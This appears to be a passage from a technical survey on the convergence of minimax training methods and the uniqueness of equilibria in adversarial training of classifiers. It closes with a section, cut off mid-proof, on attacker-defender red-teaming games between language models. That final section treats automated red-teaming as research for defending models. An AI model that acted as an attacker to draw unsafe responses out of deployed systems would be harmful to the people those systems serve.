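For f = xy, F is always perpendicular to the line from the solution to the current point. A plain step therefore moves along a tangent to a circle around the solution and lands outside the circle. By Pythagoras, each step of size η multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + η². Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it. For example, 1,000 steps of 0.01 add up to the same total as 20 steps of 0.5, and they still increase the squared distance by about 10%.

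Bounding the players' choices doesn't help either. *Primal Methods for Constrained Variational Inequalities* (2026) proves that for this rotation on a disk of radius 1, no method in its single-step class makes the last iterate's gap vanish, whatever the schedule of step sizes. The plain method fails because every step lengthens z and returning to the disk only cuts the length back to 1, so the distance from the centre never falls.

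Extragradient measures F after the turn has begun. On this game the real step works out to

−ηF(ẑ) = −ηF(z) − η²z,

which is the old tangent step plus a pull straight towards the solution. The pull outweighs the tangent's outward drift as long as η is below 1.

For a general game, a first-order approximation gives F(ẑ) ≈ F(z) − ηJF(z), where J is the Jacobian from the previous section, so looking ahead adds η²JF(z) to the plain step. If J consists only of coupling between the players, which causes rotation, this term points inwards. If J consists of ordinary curvature, there is no rotation, and the term opposes the step and slows it down. For example, when one player minimises x²/2 with step size 0.5, the plain method halves x at each step, while extragradient only reduces it to three quarters of its value.

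A still more stable rule evaluates F at the new point, zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − ηF(zₖ₊₁). On f = xy, each step multiplies the squared distance to the solution by 1/(1 + η²), which is 0.8 for η = 0.5, close to extragradient's 0.8125. But zₖ₊₁ appears on both sides of the rule, and Sohrabi and colleagues note that solving for it generally takes much more computation than an explicit step.

### What a little curvature does

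Now add the penalties from the previous section's worked example, f = (μ/2)x² + xy − (μ/2)y², with μ = 0.1. A plain step multiplies the squared distance by

(1 − ημ)² + η² = 1 − 2ημ + η²(1 + μ²).

This factor is below 1 only if η < 2μ/(1 + μ²), which is about 0.198. With a step size of 0.5, the plain method still diverges, and the squared distance grows about 17-fold in 20 steps. Even at the best step size, about 0.099, the squared distance shrinks by only 1% per step. Extragradient with a step size of 0.5 multiplies the squared distance by 0.696 per step, leaving 0.0007 of the original after 20 steps.

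With μ = 0.01, the plain gradient method at its best step size takes about 6,900 steps to halve the squared distance to the solution, while extragradient with a step size of 0.5 takes about three.

The same calculation works for any strongly monotone F that is also *L-Lipschitz*, meaning that F(z) and F(z′) differ by at most L times the distance between z and z′. One plain step multiplies the squared distance to the solution by at most 1 − 2ημ + η²L². The best step size for this bound is μ/L², which makes the factor 1 − μ²/L². A penalty therefore makes the plain method converge, but a weak penalty requires tiny steps. If a training scheme relies on a small KL penalty for stability, weakening the penalty without reducing the step size can make a convergent run diverge.

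### Convergence rates

Published convergence rates use different measures of error. The duality gap suits bounded sets, but on an unbounded set it can be infinite even near a solution. For f = xy at the point (0.01, 0), for example, player y can make 0.01y arbitrarily large. Theorists then either restrict the comparison to a bounded region around the solution or use the norm of F, which is zero at a solution of an unconstrained problem. Sohrabi and colleagues call the squared norm the de facto measure when the variables are network weights. In a convex-concave game, the tangent inequality from the previous section implies that the gap over a region of diameter D is at most D times the norm of F.

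The table gives the error after k steps, up to constant factors, for L-Lipschitz F without noise. In the last row, c is a positive constant that depends on the method.

| Method | F | Measure | Model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, shrinking steps, bounded set | monotone | duality gap | average | 1/√k |
| Plain | monotone | any | last | need not shrink |
| Extragradient | monotone | restricted duality gap | average | 1/k |
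| Extragradient, optimistic | monotone | norm of F | last | 1/√k |
| Anchored versions of both | monotone | norm of F | last | 1/k |
| Plain, step μ/L² | strongly monotone | distance | last | (1 − μ²/L²)^(k/2) |
| Extragradient, optimistic, step of order 1/L | strongly monotone | distance | last | (1 − cμ/L)^k |

Tran-Dinh, Sohrabi and colleagues, and Shen and Kılınç-Karzan (2026), in *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities*, collect the results that the monotone rows follow. Many of these results are recent. Korpelevich proved that the extragradient iterates converge, but the first convergence rates for the last iterate date from 2020.

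The rate is only 1/√k, even though the distance on f = xy shrank geometrically, because it has to hold for all monotone problems, including those with slow rotations. On f = σxy with a small σ, extragradient multiplies the squared distance by about 1 − η²σ² per step, so with σ = 0.01 and η = 0.5 it takes about 28,000 steps to halve the squared distance. From a starting distance of 1, the norm of F after k steps is about σ·exp(−η²σ²k/2). For a given k, this norm is largest when σ = 1/(η√k), where it is about 0.6/(η√k).

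The worst-case problem changes with k, though. On any fixed problem, the error eventually falls faster than 1/√k. Shen and Kılınç-Karzan report proofs of this for the restricted gap.

Anchoring gives a better guarantee because the pull toward the starting point is equally strong at every rotation speed. If βₖ changed slowly enough for the method to settle, the pull and the rotation would balance at a point where the norm of F is below βₖ/η for every σ. Since βₖ shrinks like 1/k, so does the norm. No method that uses only F can improve on this order in the worst case. However, a better worst-case rate doesn't guarantee faster training on a given problem. On f = xy, anchoring is slower than extragradient because it keeps the players at a distance of order 1/k from the solution, while extragradient converges geometrically.

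In another interpretation, by Sohrabi and colleagues, the anchor is a strongly convex penalty centred on z₀. It temporarily makes F strongly monotone and then fades, so it doesn't shift the final solution as a fixed penalty would.

All these methods need a suitable step size, and the theory usually derives it from L, which nobody knows for a large network. For monotone problems, Shen and Kılınç-Karzan remove the need to know L by using extragradient methods that adjust the step size during the run. These methods keep a last-iterate rate faster than 1/√k, even if L is finite only locally. Rates for nonmonotone problems need other conditions, which a later section covers.

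### Why the last model matters more than the average

Many classical guarantees concern the average of all the models seen during training. In the xy game with alternating play, this average tends to the solution (0, 0), but the players keep circling that point at a distance of about 1, so no single model along the way is a good solution.

This average is meaningful for tabular policies because averaging two policies' probabilities gives another policy, and the expected reward is linear in those probabilities. It is not linear in a network's weights. Two networks that differ only by a swap of hidden units behave identically, but the network halfway between them can behave quite differently. The proof that the average has a small gap uses convexity in whatever is being averaged, so it doesn't apply to weights. Developers do keep running averages of weights, which requires storing one more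 copy of the network, but this is a heuristic in a non-convex problem.

Averaging behaviour instead of weights would mean saving the models from training and drawing one at random for each use. A thousand checkpoints of a model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, take up 14 terabytes. The guarantee would also depend on the attacker not knowing which checkpoint is in use. An attacker who can probe the model for a while is attacking a single checkpoint, which may be easy to exploit. A developer can therefore realistically deploy only one model from the run, such as the last.

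*Best-iterate* rates are a partial substitute. They guarantee that at least one of the first k models had a small error, but finding it requires measuring the error of every model.

Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, turn average guarantees into last-iterate ones for games in which payoffs are linear in each player's strategy. Each player plays the running average of an underlying learning method, so the current strategy is itself the average. Because payoffs are linear, the player can use successive payoffs to work out the feedback that the underlying method needs. In two-player zero-sum games, the duality gap after k rounds is of order log(d)/k, where d is the larger number of actions available to either player. Earlier last-iterate bounds with the same dependence on k grew with a power of d. The difference is enormous for language,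 where a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 1,150. The construction requires payoffs that are linear in what each player controls, which holds for tabular policies but not for network weights.

One version of the optimistic method updates probabilities by multiplying them instead of adding to them. The average of its iterates converges at a good rate, but Cai and colleagues cite a proof that its last iterate can converge arbitrarily slowly. The speed of last-iterate convergence therefore depends on the choice of geometry as well as the look-ahead.

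Another approach is regularisation, which adds a penalty to make the game strongly monotone. The last iterate then converges geometrically to the penalised game's solution. With a penalty proportional to the target error ε, about log(1/ε)/ε steps give an ε-approximate equilibrium of the original game. But the trainer has to fix ε in advance, and the guarantee covers only the end of the run. Shrinking the penalty during training removes that restriction, but the known convergence rate drops to roughly k^(−1/4), where k is the number of steps.

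### Noisy gradients

Extragradient needs two gradients per step, and network training estimates each from a small random batch of data. The trainer can use the same batch for both or draw a new one for the second. Yoon and Loizou (2026) show in *On Same-Sample and Independent-Sample Stochastic Extragradient for Monotone Variational Inequalities* that this choice can determine whether training converges.

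Their counterexamples use two equally likely batches whose average is the pure rotation of the xy game, ignoring direction. Let R be a quarter turn, so that applying R twice turns z into −z. In the first game, one batch gives 2z + Rz and the other gives −2z + Rz, so both rotate z the same way, but one moves it toward the solution and the other moves it away. In the second game, the batches give 3Rz and −Rz, which rotate z in opposite directions at different speeds. The table gives the average change per step in the logarithm of the distance to the solution, for a small step size γ.

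| Two batches | Same batch in both half-steps | Independent batches |
|---|---|---|
| 2z + Rz and −2z + Rz | +1.5γ² (diverges) | −2.5γ² (converges) |
| 3Rz and −Rz | −2.5γ² (converges) | +1.5γ² (diverges) |

The verdicts are for steps of γ = 1/√(k + 1), with which a diverging run's distance grows roughly like k^1.5.

The difference comes from the look-ahead term, which applies two batch operators in succession. If the batches are independent, the expected result is the average operator applied twice, R(Rz) = −z, which is the inward pull that makes extragradient work. If the same batch is used twice, each batch operator is applied to its own output. In the first game, (2 + R)² and (−2 + R)² average to +3, so the term pushes outward instead. In the second game, the squares of 3R and −R average to −5, so reuse strengthens the inward pull, and neither rule is better in general.

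Shrinking the steps faster does not make the iterates converge to the solution in the first game. Yoon and Loizou prove that under either rule, if the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, as with steps proportional to 1/k, the distance converges to a random positive value. A known remedy is to make the trial step larger than the real one, with each shrinking at its own rate. On unbounded sets, this makes the last iterate converge with probability 1 when the batches are independent. It can still diverge with a shared batch, and Yoon and Loizou construct a game where both the last iterate and the weighted average go to infinity.

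Using the same batch for the trial and real steps also requires every batch's operator to be Lipschitz, not just their average. The paper's example has a single variable x between 0 and some upper limit of at least 2. One batch's operator is 2x below 1 and −1 from 1 upwards, and the other's is 0 below 1 and 3 from 1 upwards. Their average is the smaller of x and 1, so the solution is x = 0. But if x starts at 1 or more, it never gets below 1. The first batch pushes x up. With the second batch, if the trial step crosses below 1, the gradient there is 0 and the real step doesn't move x. ReLU networks have gradients that jump in this way, so the condition is restrictive in practice.

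Anchoring helps with noise too. Sohrabi and colleagues drop the look-ahead and instead move part of the way back towards z₀, then take one noisy step from there. The expected norm of F at the last iterate falls like k^(−1/4), without growing batches or *variance reduction*, which combines gradients from several points to cancel noise. *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Kim and Alacaoglu, 2026) reaches the same rate when the players' choices are constrained. The best earlier rate in that setting, among methods that don't need the length of the run fixed in advance, was k^(−1/5). Using variance reduction and two gradients per step improves the new rate to k^(−1/2).

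A rate of k^(−1/4) is slow because halving the error takes 16 times as many steps. Sohrabi and colleagues tested their method on f = xy from (1, 1), with noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each component of F. After 1,000 gradient evaluations, its squared norm of F was nearly ten times smaller than that of any competitor, including two extragradient variants that made almost no progress. Their theorem proves that the error goes to zero, but its constants are so large that the bound for this game after 1,000 steps is about 99. The squared norm starts at only 2, so the bound is uninformative for a run of that length.

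### What the methods cost

| Method | Evaluations of F per step | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, simultaneous or alternating | 1 | none |
| Extragradient | 2 | a copy of the weights |
| Optimistic | 1 | the previous gradient |
| Anchored optimistic | 1 | the previous gradient and the starting weights |

Each extra copy of a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an opponent that is a second network needs extra copies of its own. RLHF often already keeps the starting model in memory as the reference for the KL penalty, and in that case an anchor would add little memory.

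Evaluations can cost more than the table suggests. When a language model learns from its own answers, evaluating F at the trial point means generating new answers with the trial weights. Extragradient then doubles the generation as well as the gradient computation, which makes the optimistic method more attractive. (Extragradient for preference games, where some of this cost can be avoided, belongs to a later section.)

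Adversarial training of image classifiers is already expensive because it runs an inner search for every weight update. *ExGrad* (2026) illustrates current practice on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Its baseline takes ten attack steps per update, so an update needs about 11 gradient computations. Extragradient on the weights, with a new attack at the trial point, would need about 22. The baseline's larger network labels 85.74% of unaltered test images correctly, and 51.84% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. (Despite its name, ExGrad is not an extragradient method. It subtracts the gradient of the loss on unaltered images.)

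The attacker's inner search also changes the dynamics. If y in the xy game is limited to [−1, 1] and always set to the value that maximizes the loss, the loss becomes |x|. Plain descent with a step of 0.5 then ends up oscillating within 0.5 of the solution and never spirals outwards. Rotation is therefore less of a problem when the attacker nearly solves its own problem at each update than when attacker and defender learn at similar speeds, as two co-trained language models do.

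No recent test appears to report how extragradient or optimistic updates affect the accuracy of robustly trained networks under attack. The nearest precedent is in image generation, where Gidel, Bérard and colleagues (2019), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, applied averaging, extragradient steps and the optimistic shortcut to networks that learn to generate images by trying to fool a second network. They combined these techniques with both ordinary stochastic gradients and Adam, a common optimiser for neural networks. Sohrabi and colleagues tested only small games and listed adversarial training at scale as future work.

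## Which forms of adversarial training for classifiers have a unique solution?

If the inner search in adversarial training always found the best attack, training would be an ordinary minimisation over the weights. The function to minimise would be the *worst-case loss*, which is the loss under the best attack on those weights. Its minimiser is the minimax solution, so whether that solution is unique depends on the function's shape.

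### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier with weights w labels an input u by the sign of w·u. The correct label t is +1 or −1, so the margin m = t(w·u) is positive when the classifier is right. Let the loss ℓ(m) be convex and decreasing, such as the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) or the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m).

An attacker who may change each feature by at most ε does the most damage by moving every feature the full distance against the sign of its weight. That lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ| for feature i, so

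max over δ of ℓ(t w·(u + δ)) = ℓ(t w·u − ε‖w‖₁),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For any fixed attack the loss is convex in w, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² makes the worst-case loss strongly convex with constant λ, so exactly one w is optimal. The penalty has to cover every parameter. With an unpenalised intercept b and training data that all carry the label +1, for instance, w = 0 and any b ≥ 1 give zero hinge loss.

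The optimal weights have a simple formula when the hinge loss is used and all margins stay below 1. Write mᵢ for the average of t·uᵢ, which measures how far feature i points towards the correct label. The average worst-case loss is then

1 − w·m + ε‖w‖₁ + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The minimiser has wᵢ = 0 whenever |mᵢ| ≤ ε, so a feature that the attacker can cancel gets no weight. Otherwise wᵢ has the sign of mᵢ and size (|mᵢ| − ε)/λ.

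### A training loop that never settles

Having an attacker and a defender take turns optimising is different from minimising the worst-case loss, and Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) showed in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that taking turns can work badly. They studied a linear classifier with hinge loss and a squared penalty. The features are independent given the label t, and feature i has mean tμᵢ. They call a feature non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε. In each round, the attacker makes its best response to the current weights, and the defender then retrains fully on the attacked data.

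A single feature with mean 0.01 and budget 0.02 shows the problem. Suppose its values lie between −1 and 1 and λ = 1, so that the defender's best weight equals the mean the defender sees. In the table, shifts and means are multiplied by the label t. The weight is zero in the first round, and by the usual convention the attacker does not shift a feature with zero weight.

| Round | Attacker's shift | Mean after the attack | Defender's new weight |
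|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 3 | +0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 4 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 5 | +0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The attack budget exceeds the feature's mean, so each attack pushes the feature past zero and makes it evidence for the opposite label. Retraining then flips the sign of the feature's weight, and the next attack pushes the feature the other way. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight on a non-robust feature is never positive twice in a row or negative twice in a row. They also prove that the full set of weights does not converge if λ is large enough and the data contain enough features with bounded variances and means below half the budget.

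A Nash equilibrium still exists. In the example, the attacker shifts the feature by −0.01t, which brings its mean to zero in both classes. The feature is then useless, so the defender gives it zero weight. At zero weight, every shift produces the same loss, so the attacker has no reason to change either. The equilibrium shift is half the maximum because a full-sized shift would overshoot zero and give the defender a usable signal, while no shift would leave the original signal in place.

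Every equilibrium of the game has the same classifier, which puts no weight on non-robust features. Balcan and colleagues prove this by comparing the losses of two supposed equilibria. It also follows from the previous subsection, because the defender's strategy in any Nash equilibrium is a minimax solution and the worst-case loss has only one minimiser. The attacker's strategy needn't be unique. If an example is so far on the correct side of the boundary that no allowed attack produces a positive hinge loss, every allowed attack on it is a best reply.

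The game is not convex-concave, because the hinge loss is convex in the attacker's choice where it would have to be concave. Take w = 1, t = 1 and u = 1, which gives the loss max(0, −δ). It is 0.5 at δ = −0.5 and 0 at δ = 0.5, and halfway between them it is 0, below their average. But that isn't what causes the cycling. In the one-feature example no margin ever reaches 1, so the loss is linear in the shift s:

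f(w, s) = 1 − w(0.01 + s) + w²/2.

This game is convex-concave, and its only equilibrium is w = 0, s = −0.01. Even plain gradient descent-ascent converges to it from nearby starting points for any step size below 1. The full best reply fails, because it jumps from one extreme to the other.

Balcan and colleagues tested the effect on synthetic data with 2,000 features. One feature equals the correct label 70% of the time, and the others have mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01. The attacker's budget is 0.02. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on unaltered test data and 0% under attack, while minimising the closed-form loss gave 70% on both. The many weak features together identify the label almost perfectly, but the attacker can reverse all of them at once, so a robust classifier must rely on the one feature that is 70% accurate.

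They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard image set, with five gradient steps between attacks. With an attack budget of 64/255 of the pixel range, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was about 80% for the closed form and 20% for alternating training. At 96/255, it was around 50% for the closed form and 0% for alternating training, and at 128/255 both had 0% accuracy.

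The results depended heavily on the number of gradient steps between attacks. With one step, the two methods were about equally robust. With two, alternating training lost 10 percentage points, and with three, almost 20. Balcan and colleagues found this surprising, but the formulas predict the one-step result, because the gradient on freshly attacked data equals the gradient of the closed-form loss wherever no weight is exactly zero. Ordinary adversarial training computes a new attack for every weight update, so their theorem is more a reason to avoid reusing old attacks than a reason to doubt the standard method.

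### Large steps and no penalty

If a linear classifier can separate the data even under attack, the unpenalised logistic loss has no minimiser, as in the earlier example with a single weight. The direction of the weights can still converge. Exactly one direction maximises the smallest margin under attack, because finding it is equivalent to a strongly convex problem, minimising ‖w‖² subject to t w·u − ε‖w‖₁ ≥ 1 for every example.

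Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove that gradient descent on the worst-case logistic loss converges to this direction for any constant step size. Earlier proofs required step sizes exponentially small in the number of features. After k steps the error in the direction is of order ln(ln k)/ln k, and they give a two-example dataset on which it shrinks no faster. Convergence is very slow, since this ratio falls only from 0.19 after a million steps to 0.12 after a trillion.

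The loss itself falls roughly like 1/k on any fixed dataset, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. For any ε below 2 and any training length T above 64/ε, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a fixed positive level, whatever the step size. If training continues, the loss goes up again infinitely often. In ordinary logistic regression, by contrast, the loss eventually decreases at every step, and a suitably large step size makes it fall like 1/T², up to logarithmic factors.

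Their dataset has a single example, with one feature of size 2 and 16T⁴ tiny features that the attacker can overwhelm. The weights on the tiny features keep jumping across zero, as in the game of Balcan and colleagues, and the ℓ₁ term adds up these small errors. For T = 100 the example has 1.6 billion features, so this exact case won't arise in practice. Still, the dataset rules out a convergence rate that holds for all separable datasets, even though the limiting direction is unique on each of them.

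### Classifiers of any shape

If the classifier may be any function of the input, adversarial training can have more than one solution. A three-point problem from *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) shows this. Half the examples have label −1 and sit at 0. The other half have label +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each example by at most 1, so it can move them all to 0, where the two labels are equally common and every classifier is wrong half the time. The best worst-case error is therefore at least 1/2. A classifier that always answers −1 achieves this error whatever the attacker does, and so does one that always answers +1.

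Adversarial training for classifiers generally has a solution. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) recounts that in two-class problems, some deterministic classifier always attains the lowest worst-case error. That error equals the highest error the attacker can force when it commits to an attack first, provided it can split the probability at one point among several destinations. The classifier and the attack form a Nash equilibrium. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (Bungert and Schmitt, 2026) lists similar existence proofs for more than two classes and for other losses, and says that uniqueness can't be expected in general.

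Worst-case error equals ordinary error plus a penalty on the length of the decision boundary, measured in a way that depends on ε and the data. With this reformulation, the problem becomes convex if classifiers may output any number between 0 and 1, and its minimisers yield optimal deterministic classifiers. It is not strictly convex, though, so it can have a continuum of solutions.

Uniqueness needs a careful definition because changing a classifier's labels in some region may make no difference if the attacker can already make the classifier fail on every example there. Frank therefore treats two best classifiers as equivalent if every classifier between them is also best. A classifier is between two others if the set of points it labels +1 contains the intersection of their +1 sets and lies inside their union. For data with a density and ε above zero, the best classifier is unique up to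 this equivalence exactly when all best classifiers expose the same share of one class to successful attack.

Frank works out several one-dimensional cases.

| Data | Best robust classifier | Unique for |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally common normal distributions with equal variances and means 2 apart | threshold halfway for ε up to 1, a constant answer from 1 on | ε < 1 |
| Two normal distributions with equal means, the narrower one having the higher peak | an interval around the mean | every ε |
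| Densities (1 + u)/6 for label −1 and (1 − u)/3 for label +1, on [−1, 1] | a threshold for small ε, a constant answer for large ε | every ε except about 0.225 |
| Uniform on [−1, 1], with label +1 having probability 1/4 left of 0 and 3/4 right of it | any threshold within ε of 0, if ε ≤ 1/3 | no ε above 0 |

With unit variances, the halfway threshold in the first case has an error of 16% without an attack, 31% at ε = 0.5 and 50% at ε = 1. For ε ≥ 1, the two constant classifiers are optimal.

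The uniform case is the most troubling. Without an attacker its best threshold is 0 and nothing else. With an attacker, a threshold c between −ε and ε exposes the classifier to an error of

1/8 + (3/8)(ε + c) + 1/8 + (3/8)(ε − c) = 1/4 + 3ε/4,

where the terms with +c count the examples labelled +1 and the terms with −c count those labelled −1. The position of the threshold cancels. For ε = 0.2 every threshold from −0.2 to 0.2 has a worst-case error of 40%, while the error on unaltered data ranges from 25% at 0 to 30% at either end. Two training runs could be equally robust and still differ by five points in ordinary accuracy.

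The solution is also unstable. The best threshold is −0.2 if the probability of label +1 on the right is slightly above 3/4, and 0.2 if it is slightly below. An arbitrarily small change in the data can therefore move the solution by 0.4, so this problem is not well-posed.

Developers can't minimise the error rate directly, so they minimise a convex substitute such as the logistic loss. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) relates the success of this substitution to uniqueness. As Frank states the result, when the data has a density, driving the worst-case convex loss to its minimum also drives the worst-case error to its minimum if and only if the best classifier is unique in the sense above.

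The three-point problem shows how the substitution can fail. The lowest possible worst-case logistic loss there is log 2, which a classifier achieves by scoring every input 0. A classifier whose scores switch sign over very short distances can get as close to log 2 as we like if its scores are small enough everywhere. But the attacker can find the wrong sign near every example, so the worst-case error is 100%, twice that of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

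### When the defender has to randomise

If the rules change slightly, so that the attacker is penalized for every example it moves or for the distance moved, no pair of deterministic choices is an equilibrium. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*.

If the attacker is penalized for each example it moves, it moves only those it can push across the decision boundary. This leaves no positive examples in a strip on the positive side of the boundary. The best classifier for the attacked data labels that strip negative, which moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one. Without a penalty, the attacker can also make moves that cause no new errors, and these can sustain an equilibrium. For example, when the two classes are normally distributed, the attacker can push every example towards the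 midpoint between them, and the boundary then stays at that midpoint.

Pinot and colleagues conclude that no deterministic classifier can be robust to every attack. This is true if it means that retraining against one attack always leaves the classifier vulnerable to another. A best deterministic classifier may still exist, because a minimax solution can exist without a Nash equilibrium, as in the (x − y)² game.

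They do prove that randomising helps in the game with a charge. For any classifier, a second classifier is trained on data altered by the best attack on the first. Choosing between the two at random, with enough weight on the original, gives a strictly lower worst-case loss than using the original alone. On CIFAR-10, a mixture with weights 0.8 and 0.2 kept 55% accuracy under an attack designed for the mixture, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. They note that the method has no certified accuracy, so a stronger attack could still reduce the 55%.

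When attacks carry no penalty, randomising helps the defender only if the choice of classifiers is restricted. In the three-point problem, Meunier and colleagues compare two classifiers, one answering +1 below −1/2 and the other answering +1 above 1/2. Each has a worst-case error of 1, and an even mixture has 3/4. They use this to motivate randomisation, but a constant classifier has a worst-case error of 1/2 without randomising, so the example shows an advantage for mixtures only when the defender must choose from those two classifiers.

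Neural networks of a fixed size are a limited class too, and Meunier and colleagues proved a general theorem for such classes. If the defender chooses a probability distribution over classifiers and the attacker chooses one over moved examples, the expected loss is linear in each. It then doesn't matter who plays first, as long as the loss is bounded and satisfies a mild continuity condition. The plain error rate of a network with continuous activations qualifies. Approximate equilibria always exist, and exact ones exist if the set of weights is closed and bounded and the loss has a further continuity property. The theorem doesn't guarantee a unique mixture, because a linear objective has no curvature.

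The same paper proves that when the loss is convex in the weights and the set of weights is convex, randomising the attack is enough and the classifier can be deterministic. For linear classifiers, this explains why the order of play doesn't matter even though the hinge loss is convex rather than concave in the attacker's perturbation.

Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, study a different game, in which the classifier is already trained. The attacker adds a small change to each input, and the defender adds a shift that can't depend on the input. If the decision boundary is flat near every example, moving straight towards it is a best attack against any defence. The defender's best reply is a shift that protects as many examples as possible, drawn at random if several are tied. This attack and defence form a Nash equilibrium.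 They point out that always using one of the tied shifts works equally well, so randomising isn't necessary. When shifts are tied, the game therefore has several equilibria.

### Deep networks

The loss of a deep network is neither concave in the attack nor convex in the weights, and the two failures have different consequences.

Without concavity, the attack is hard to compute. Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum and miss an input with a much higher loss. But the uniqueness proof for linear classifiers doesn't need concavity, because it only takes a maximum over a set of attacks. The same proof works for a deep network if the developer freezes every layer except the last. The scores are then linear in the remaining weights, so the usual losses are convex in them for every attacked input. With a squared penalty on those weights, exactly one last layer is optimal, however complicated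 the network's response to an attack. Finding it still requires solving a hard search problem for every example.

Losing convexity in the weights removes the guarantee of a unique solution. Feng and Paudice analyse a model with two weights, a and b, that predicts b(a + u) from an input u. It trains on one example with input 0 and target 0, and the attacker can move the input by up to ε. The largest error is (|a| + ε)|b|. Half the square of this error is not jointly convex in a and b, because for positive a its matrix of second derivatives has determinant −3(a + ε)²b², which is negative whenever b isn't zero.

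Without the attacker, the model fits the example if a = 0 or b = 0. If a = 0, the prediction is bu, so different values of b give different functions. With the attacker, only b = 0 is optimal. Every solution then predicts zero everywhere, so the function is unique, but a can still take any value. Adding a squared penalty would make the weights unique too, at a = b = 0. In larger networks a penalty is not enough, because swapping two hidden units changes neither the outputs nor the penalty.

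Best networks exist under weak conditions. In addition to the earlier existence result for bounded weights, Gao and colleagues show that on a finite sample, the networks with the highest adversarial accuracy include an open region of weight space. Adversarial accuracy on a finite sample depends only on how many examples the network classifies correctly under attack, so it often stays the same when every weight changes slightly. Developers who select models by measured robust accuracy therefore choose among many tied networks.

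Feng and Paudice also trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and tracked the loss's curvature, using the largest eigenvalue of its second-derivative matrix in the weights, computed with the attacked images held fixed. In ordinary training with step size η, this eigenvalue typically rises to about 2/η and oscillates around that level. In adversarial training, it rose at first, then oscillated with a downward trend. When they changed the images randomly instead of attacking them, it behaved as in ordinary training. So the attacks themselves change which region of weight space training visits. These measurements don't show whether the loss is convex there, because convexity depends on the smallest eigenvalue.

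### What an imperfect attack does to the gradient

Software for adversarial training finds an attack δ*, treats it as a constant, and differentiates the loss with respect to the weights. By Danskin's theorem, this gives the gradient of the worst-case loss if δ* is the only best attack. If there are several best attacks, the worst-case loss can have a kink where the gradient does not exist. Bungert and Schmitt call a unique best attack too strong an assumption for most real situations, and say that practitioners largely ignore the issue. For linear classifiers, the kinks occur where a weight is exactly zero, and the optimal weights of non-robust features are zero.

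In practice, attacks are also approximate. Let κ be the gap between the maximum loss and the loss under the attack found. A small κ doesn't imply a small gradient error. Suppose the loss is δw and the attacker chooses δ = 1 or δ = −1, so the worst-case loss is |w|. At w = 0.001, choosing δ = −1 gives a κ of only 0.002, but the gradient is −1 instead of 1, so gradient descent moves w away from the solution, w = 0.

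For a convex problem the damage stays limited. Let φ be the worst-case loss and g the gradient computed with the approximate attack. Then for every other weight vector w′,

φ(w′) ≥ φ(w) − κ + g·(w′ − w).

This holds because the loss under one particular attack lies above its tangent and never exceeds φ. Small enough gradient steps therefore bring the worst-case loss of the averaged weights to within about κ of its minimum. With the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², weights whose loss is within κ of the minimum are within √(2κ/λ) of the solution. For κ = 0.01, this bound is 0.14 when λ = 1 and 1.4 when λ = 0.01.

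Meunier and colleagues prove a similar bound for mixtures of L fixed classifiers, where training adjusts only the mixing probabilities. If losses are at most M and the attack search gets each classifier's average loss right to within κ, the best mixture found in T steps has a worst-case loss within

2κ + 2M√(L/T)

of the optimum. With four classifiers, M = 1 and 10,000 steps, the second term is 0.04. An attack error of κ = 0.05 adds another 0.1, which longer training can't remove. They note that computing the attack exactly is usually NP-hard even in this setting.

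For deep networks the tangent inequality fails because the loss is not convex in the weights, so a small κ no longer guarantees a nearly optimal model. The weight gradient would still be reliable if the loss were strongly concave in the attack. With concavity constant ν, an attack whose loss is within κ of the maximum lies within √(2κ/ν) of the best attack. If the weight gradient changes by at most B per unit change in the attack, its error is at most B√(2κ/ν). ReLU networks are not strongly concave in this way, because their scores are linear in the input between kinks and the hinge and logistic losses are convex in the score. A second search from another starting point can therefore find an attack with nearly the same loss but a very different weight gradient.

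## Does training an attacker and a defender language model together have one equilibrium?

For tabular policies, an attacker-defender game between language models has an equilibrium, but linear rewards don't guarantee that it is the only one. Two papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning address this differently. In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues train one model in both roles of a zero-sum game. They prove that the game's equilibria are safe, though there can be many. In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues train two models with a KL penalty and with rewards that conflict but don't sum to zero. This game has exactly one equilibrium for tabular policies, but the defender still gives some harmful answers there.

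### Why the zero-sum equilibria are safe

In the idealised Self-RedTeam game, the defender earns −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a plain refusal and at most 1 for any other safe response. The safety theorem covers every prompt, including those the equilibrium attacker never sends.

Liu and colleagues argue by contradiction, but the same reasoning can be written as a direct proof. Let V be the defender's expected reward at the equilibrium, and let r(a) be its expected reward when the prompt is a.

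- The defender could refuse everything and earn 0. Since it can't gain by switching, V ≥ 0.
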